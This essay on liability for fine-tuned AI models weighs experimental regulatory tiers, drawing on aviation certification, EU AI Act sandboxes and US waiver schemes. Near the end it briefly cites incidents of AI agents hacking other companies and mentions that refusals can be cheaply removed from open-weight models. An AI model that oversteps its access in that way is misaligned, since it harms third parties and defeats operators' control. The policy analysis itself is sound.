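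In the United States, the patient would probably sue the supplier, the hospital and the original developer. The negligence claim against the supplier looks strong if the supplier never tested whether the fine-tuned model copied doses correctly. To win against the original developer, the patient would have to show that the model was already defective or that the developer should have warned about fine-tuning.

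| What the evidence shows | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The original makes the same error as often | Supplier liable; developer too if its model was defective | Either may be liable, depending on the state |
| Fine-tuning introduced the error | Supplier liable; developer usually has a defence unless it controlled the change | Supplier liable if careless or if the software is a product; developer liable mainly for failing to warn |
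| Nobody can tell | Supplier liable; court may presume the case against the developer if a defect is likely | Claim against the developer usually fails |

The European entries assume that the patient's country has put the Directive into law.

### Proving which version was at fault

An expert can estimate the probability that fine-tuning caused the error by running the same notes through both models. If the derivative errs at a rate *d* and the original at a rate *o*, and fine-tuning only added errors, that probability is (*d* − *o*) ÷ *d*. With invented rates of 10 errors per 1,000 letters for the derivative and 2 for the original, it is 80 per cent. If the original made 6 errors per 1,000, it would be 40 per cent.

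American civil courts normally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so they could attribute an error to the modification if the derivative's error rate is more than twice the original's. Some courts already reason this way about whether a chemical caused a disease. Errors this rare take thousands of runs to measure, since 100 letters from each model would probably contain one mistake in total. Investigators can still run those tests, which is far more than they could do with a crashed aircraft.

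By the time of the lawsuit, however, the developer may have withdrawn the original from its API, and the supplier may have overwritten its own model with a newer version. The Directive punishes a defendant for withholding evidence it has, but does not clearly punish one that deleted a model before anybody complained. A duty to keep a copy of the exact version that was in use would help injured people as well as regulators.

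American courts can also shift the burden of proof to the defendants when nobody can tell which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's supreme court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. A patient could use this reasoning only after showing that both companies had been careless, which is difficult if the original developer tested its model well and warned about fine-tuning.

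### Modifiers who cannot pay

A small company has less reason to be careful if a large claim would bankrupt it. Suppose a supplier has assets worth €200,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that its model will cause €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €50,000, so a €10,000 test that removes the risk is well worth running. But the supplier can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only €2,000, and it will skip the test if it cares only about money.

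If the company that fine-tuned the model is insolvent, the Directive protects patients as long as another liable company can pay. There may be no such company if the fault lay entirely in the fine-tuning and the original developer has a good defence. The Directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

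Compulsory insurance would address the problem more directly. An insurer that had to cover the full €5 million would charge at least €50,000 or insist on the test. Aviation insurers do something similar when they require the new owner of a home-built aircraft to train in that type before they will cover the first flight. However, the EU's Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, and insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk of a fine-tuned model.

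For now, some insurers are moving away from covering AI harm. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies. A supplier could therefore become strictly liable for its model and find at the same time that its policy does not cover that liability.

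## Whether an experimental tier helps innovation and contains risk

An experimental tier, which lets people use unapproved products within limits, could build up the record of claims that insurers lack for fine-tuned models. Supporters say it helps innovation without exposing outsiders to more risk. Aviation provides some evidence that it helps innovation, but protecting outsiders depends on limits that are much harder to impose on a model file than on an aircraft.

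### A homebuilt instrument reaches Cessnas

Dynon developed its EFIS-D10A flight display for homebuilt aircraft, and in April 2016 the FAA approved it for some ordinary light aircraft. The display replaces the attitude indicator, which shows a pilot in cloud whether the wings are level. It sold for less than $2,300, according to AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft*.

An instrument like the Dynon display normally needs its own FAA authorisation as well as a supplemental type certificate for the installation. EAA (2016) announced that the FAA had dropped the first requirement for the Dynon display. Instead, the display met an industry standard for avionics, and FAA staff observed a test flight in EAA's Cessna 172.

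The display was 14 years old by then, according to *Technique*, a column published by the pilots' association AOPA. Dynon equipment was already in 15,000 of the roughly 35,000 experimental and light-sport aircraft in the United States. The approval gave the company access to part of a market of about 140,000 piston aircraft, beginning with a few Cessna and Piper models.

It is less clear how much the display's years of use in homebuilt aircraft contributed to the approval. EAA called the technology "proven", but its announcement cites the industry standard and the test flight and gives no failure rates from aircraft already using the display.

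The FAA also adopted a wider policy that year on safety equipment that no regulation requires. The FAA fact sheet *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* dates the policy to July 2016, but the FAA's policy text, *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), is dated 31 March. That is six days before the Dynon announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted the policy. Croft's *Seeing NORSEE Benefits*, an article for the FAA's safety magazine, traces the policy to an earlier one on instruments that help pilots avoid a stall.

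By the end of February 2019 the FAA had issued about a dozen approvals under the policy, for products ranging from USB chargers to a two-inch flight display. A maker of sun visors got its first approval in six weeks, compared with 18 months to two years for a supplemental certificate. The display's maker said it saved about 90 per cent on costs. These time and cost figures come from the companies. The shortcut is for equipment whose failure would have only minor consequences, and complex autopilots that move the main flight controls still needed a supplemental certificate.

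### Innovation caused or merely diverted

The AOPA columnist, who flies a homebuilt, argues that makers of experimental instruments can improve them faster because they avoid the slow authorisation process. Garmin sells both experimental and certified instruments. Its experimental G3X has a touchscreen, simpler menus and a 328-page manual, nearly 300 pages shorter than the manual for its certified G1000. But the G1000 is an older design, so regulation may not explain all of the difference.

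Certification costs may instead have kept new instruments out of Cessnas, leading manufacturers to sell them for homebuilts, the market that remained open. The Dynon case fits this explanation well. The FAA approved an old product once it accepted a cheaper kind of evidence, so Cessna owners may have waited years for reasons that had little to do with safety. If certification had been cheaper, Dynon might have sold to both markets from the start.

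Both explanations could be partly right. A small company may need sales before it can afford even a cheap approval, and homebuilders provided those sales. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare countries with similar certification costs but different experimental rules. None of these accounts includes such a comparison.

The difference affects the remedy. If expensive approval is the main obstacle, regulators can make approval cheaper, which also helps people who would never buy an experimental product. The FAA also tried this in 2017, when it replaced many detailed design rules for small aircraft with requirements for what a design must achieve.

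### From a kit to a certified aeroplane

Some companies have moved from homebuilt kits to certified aircraft. Lance Neibauer, a graphic designer, showed his first homebuilt in 1985 and found so many buyers that he went into the kit business. His four-seat Lancair ES kit later inspired a factory-built aeroplane, the Columbia 300. According to Plane & Pilot's *From Lancair 200 To Columbia 400*, the certified Columbia line looks much like the ES but has no parts in common with it.

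AOPA's *Launching Columbia*, written while the company was still seeking certification, explains some of the changes. A kit has to suit someone working in a garage, but a factory can make an 11-metre wing in one piece. The engineers also redesigned the fuselage moulds and nearly all the control surfaces, and spent a lot of time on how the aircraft behaved near a stall. In one test, the aircraft had to turn through a complete circle without entering a spin while the pilot held the stick fully back and the rudder fully to one side. Two people at Lancair said the ES could not have met the certification rules as it stood, although many pilots who had flown both aircraft found the ES more engaging.

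The kit business therefore gave Neibauer customers, experience with composite materials and a reputation, but not a design he could certify. Cirrus had a similar start. Only about 13 examples of its first kit, the VK-30, existed, but the lessons from it led the founders to the certified SR20 and SR22, which became best-sellers. These cases support the claim that an experimental tier helps people learn to build better products, but they are weak evidence that it can replace the tests a product needs before general sale.

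### The safety continuum

The FAA has more than two categories of aircraft. It places them on a "safety continuum", with stricter certification as the public's exposure to risk increases. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025) explains that this exposure depends on what the aircraft can do and how people may use it.

Since 2004 the continuum has had a middle category, light-sport aircraft. Factories can sell these without a type certificate if they declare that the aircraft meet an industry standard. The 2025 MOSAIC rule expands this category. The comparison below draws on *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View*, published by LAMA, a light-aircraft manufacturers' association.

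| | Amateur-built | Light-sport under MOSAIC | Small, type-certificated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers or cargo for hire | No | No | Usually allowed |
| Paid work such as aerial inspection | No | Some | Yes |
| Flight over densely populated areas | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Who vouches for the design | Nobody | Manufacturer | FAA |

MOSAIC removes the category's weight limit, raises its top speed from 120 to 250 knots and allows aeroplanes with four seats instead of two. The new certification rules took effect on 24 July 2026.

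The FAA has allowed homebuilts for more than 70 years and is keeping the experimental category open. But it hopes the larger light-sport category will lead buyers to choose aircraft that meet higher standards. *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), the original proposal, notes that light-sport aircraft have had a lower accident rate than homebuilts. It is too early to tell whether the larger category will draw buyers away from homebuilts.

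The middle category, light-sport aircraft, also has problems. In 2010 the FAA assessed 14 manufacturers and found that most could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards they had declared, and it responded with regular audits. The safety record the agency cites comes mostly from light two-seaters, so it is weaker evidence for four-seaters that fly twice as fast.

A similar middle tier might suit the hospital supplier better than an experimental tier. The supplier could declare that its model had passed a published set of tests, and a regulator could audit a sample of these declarations. The 2010 findings suggest that the audits should start immediately.

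### What thousands of test hours prove

In *The 10,000 Hour Flight Test Programme*, an essay on airworthiness, Hoeltken explains why the homebuilt fleet's flight hours do not prove some aviation enthusiasts' claim that much of certification is unnecessary. If 500 people build an RV-7 kit and each flies 25 test hours, they fly 12,500 hours in total, while certifying the design might take only 200 to 300. But those 12,500 hours are spread across 500 slightly different aircraft, and few of the builders are trained test pilots.

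Poor workmanship can hide a fault in the design. Early versions of the Long-EZ, a homebuilt aircraft with a small wing at the front, could pitch nose-down in rain because the water disturbed the smooth airflow over that wing. On some badly finished aircraft the airflow was never smooth, so rain made no difference and a builder testing one would not have found the fault.

Hoeltken overstates how much official scrutiny homebuilts receive, since no official has to see the results of their test flights. The essay's evidence about untrained testers also weakens its claim that this testing explains why the fleet flies acceptably. But the main objection, that hours flown in varied homebuilts do not validate a production design, is sound.

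AI models avoid part of the problem because copies are identical, so a million letters written by one derivative are good evidence of how it will handle similar letters. If 500 different derivatives wrote them, the letters would be much weaker evidence about any one derivative, and weaker still about the next one somebody makes. In a parallel to the Long-EZ fault, a clumsy derivative might pass a safety test because it cannot answer a dangerous question usefully, while a better-trained version would fail.

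### The EU's AI sandboxes

Outside aviation, experimental tiers are often called regulatory sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research note, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox for AI systems running, either its own or one shared with other member states. The original deadline was August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027 (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

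The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* describes how a regulatory sandbox works. Before the company puts a system on the market, it and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests under real conditions. The authority advises the company, supervises the tests and can stop them if the company cannot deal with a significant risk. It then writes an exit report, which later assessors must take into account favourably.

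The authorities cannot fine a prospective provider under the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but the provider remains liable for any damage to third parties. This is sensible because the state waives its own penalties but preserves injured people's claims. However, the article does not require the provider to carry insurance.

The hospital supplier would gain little from a sandbox, because its model is probably not high-risk. A company that fine-tunes a model to screen job applicants has more reason to join. If its country waits until the deadline to open a sandbox, the company will have four months to use it before the high-risk rules for recruitment tools begin.

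The AI Office may set up an EU-wide sandbox, but only for systems it supervises. The explanatory text of the EU's Digital Omnibus indicates that these are mainly systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Most modifiers would therefore need a national sandbox.

According to Marcelin, only Spain had a working regulatory sandbox in August 2025, and it hosted 12 high-risk systems. Sixteen countries had not yet announced their plans. Marcelin also warns that companies may choose the most lenient country. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in December 2026 member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field, including procedures for ending harmful experiments and guidance on evaluating results. The principles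 are only a recommendation. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal behind them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

### American waivers

The SANDBOX Act, which US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask for exemptions from federal regulations through a programme run by the White House science office. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they plan to reduce them. As introduced, the bill allows two-year waivers that a company could renew for up to ten years in total, which would make the exemption closer to a permanent change in the law than to an experiment.

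The bill would help makers of medical AI more than most modifiers, who are subject to few federal safety rules that could be waived. Unlike amateur-built aircraft, which always come with standard limits on their use, systems under a waiver would have whatever protections officials negotiated with each company.

Utah has had a scheme of this kind since 2024. A state office can agree to temporarily reduce penalties or relax state rules for a company in return for safeguards and information about the results. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews routine prescriptions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work without review.

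This resembles the test period for a homebuilt aircraft, but 250 cases can reveal only fairly common errors. If a tester finds no errors in *n* independent cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Even if all 250 renewals were correct, the system might still make a serious mistake in up to about one case in 80.

### Results from Britain's financial sandbox

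The best-known measurements come from Britain's financial sandbox, where the regulator lets selected firms test products on a limited number of customers. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche studied whether taking part helped firms raise money. The regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so they could compare changes in entrants' funding with changes at firms that had not entered. Entrants raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years and became 50 per cent more likely to raise any capital.

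This design accounts for some of the differences between firms but not all. The regulator chose promising applicants, and a firm might apply just when it is ready to look for investors. Investors may also have treated admission as an official endorsement, much as a buyer might misread the FAA's list of approved kits. If so, they may have diverted some of the extra money from equally good firms outside the sandbox.

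Capital raised is also a poor measure of a product's usefulness, and it does not measure harm to customers. The study therefore moderately supports the claim about innovation, in one industry and one country, and offers almost no support for the claim about risk. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits.

### Which limits could bind a model

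The limits on homebuilt aircraft do not depend on the aircraft working properly. Similar limits could apply to a derivative model kept on a server that a regulator can inspect, but hardly any would remain effective once the weights were published.

| Limit | Homebuilt aircraft | Model on a supervised server | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Test area, then restricted routes | Named sites and accounts | Anywhere |
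| People exposed | Essential crew, later passengers | Chosen users and people affected by the output | Anyone |
| Payment | No carriage for hire | Contract can ban sales, and records can reveal breaches | Licence can ban sales but is hard to enforce |
| Number | One aircraft per certificate | Cap on users or requests | Unlimited copies |
| Withdrawal | FAA can suspend the certificate | Operator can switch the model off | Nobody can recall the copies |

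Keeping a model on one server does not contain the effects of its output. The hospital supplier could keep its model in a locked room, but patients would still take the discharge letters home. The useful boundary is the point at which somebody acts on the output. The AI Act's rules for real-world tests outside sandboxes reflect this, as they generally require participants' consent and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

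Because AI agents can act without waiting for a person, the operator has to control which outside systems they can reach as well as who can log in to the model. The incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies show that login controls alone are not enough. Running the model on a controlled server also no longer contains the risk if somebody steals the weights.

Containing a derivative is also less useful if anyone can easily make another, so an experimental tier can contain accidents better than deliberate misuse. Suppose the hospital supplier's fine-tuning has removed an open-weight model's refusals. Keeping the derivative on a server protects patients from its dosing errors, but does little to stop criminals, who can remove the refusals from their own copy of the original model for a few dollars.

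Safeguards on published weights do not reliably survive tampering, so the only dependable limit is what the model is unable to do. A developer could test for that limit before release, as OpenAI did by trying to make gpt-oss dangerous. A model that passed might be safe enough to publish, but the test results would be the reason to allow it, and an experimental tier is meant for products that lack such evidence. A modifier could also run the model on a server first and publish the weights later if the results were good.

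### Conditions for an AI tier

No existing scheme combines all the limits that an experimental tier for modified models would need. A workable version might have these conditions:

1. The modifier registers the original model, the changes and the intended use, and keeps a copy of every version it runs.
2. The weights stay on named servers with logs that the authority can read. The model can reach only the outside systems that the test requires.
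3. Testing begins with old records, so that nobody depends on the output.
4. In live use, a qualified person checks each output before anyone acts on it. People it may affect know about the test and can refuse.
5. The authority caps the number of cases and sets an end date. It raises the cap only after seeing the results.
6. The modifier reports serious errors, carries insurance, and stops if errors exceed a rate fixed in advance.
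7. The final version must pass the ordinary approval process before it leaves the tier. If the modifier retrains the model, the testing starts again.

The tier should exclude models that could give substantial help with weapons or major cyberattacks, because a cap of ten users does little to reduce the risk if one of them can cause a disaster. Researchers may still need to study such models, but under security rules designed for that purpose.

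The hospital supplier could begin by testing the model on 3,000 archived sets of notes. If the model made no dangerous dosing errors, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, assuming that the old notes resemble new ones. The authority might then allow 200 live letters. At a rate of one in 1,000, those letters would include an average of 0.2 dangerous drafts. If doctors caught nine out of ten, the chance of a wrong dose reaching a patient would be about one in 50.

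The 200 live letters would add little to what the supplier knew about the error rate. They would be useful mainly for finding out whether doctors read the drafts carefully, which the supplier cannot learn from archived notes. Since the supplier can do most of its testing on archived notes, the live stage can be small.

### The case against a tier

The main argument against creating an experimental tier now is that most modifiers do not need permission to release a model, so a tier would have no approval process to exempt them from. Careful companies might join a voluntary tier while reckless ones carried on as before, and a compulsory tier would amount to a new licensing system.

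If governments introduce approval and it proves too expensive, they could make it cheaper. The FAA's equipment policy and MOSAIC both let companies sell products with less official testing while still requiring them to meet a standard. The FDA's change plans let device makers release updates without a new submission for each one. These options would help the hospital supplier without requiring patients to accept an unapproved model.

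Limits also tend to weaken once companies depend on a tier. According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, MOSAIC lets the agency permit some experimental aircraft to fly over densely populated areas in all phases of flight. Such exceptions may be reasonable, but each one removes some of the protection that justified the lighter rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) criticizes the AI Act more broadly as a space for perpetual experimentation and therefore a less stable regulatory environment.

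Close supervision is expensive, so a tier that provided it, like Spain's sandbox, would reach only a tiny share of modifiers. A tier open to all modifiers would have to rely on their own reports.

These objections are persuasive for most modified models today, but weaker for products that already need approval and whose safety depends on how people use them. If the hospital supplier's model began recommending doses, it might need FDA authorisation, and no test on archived notes could show whether a tired doctor would question a bad recommendation. A small, supervised trial could help answer that before the model was used on every ward.
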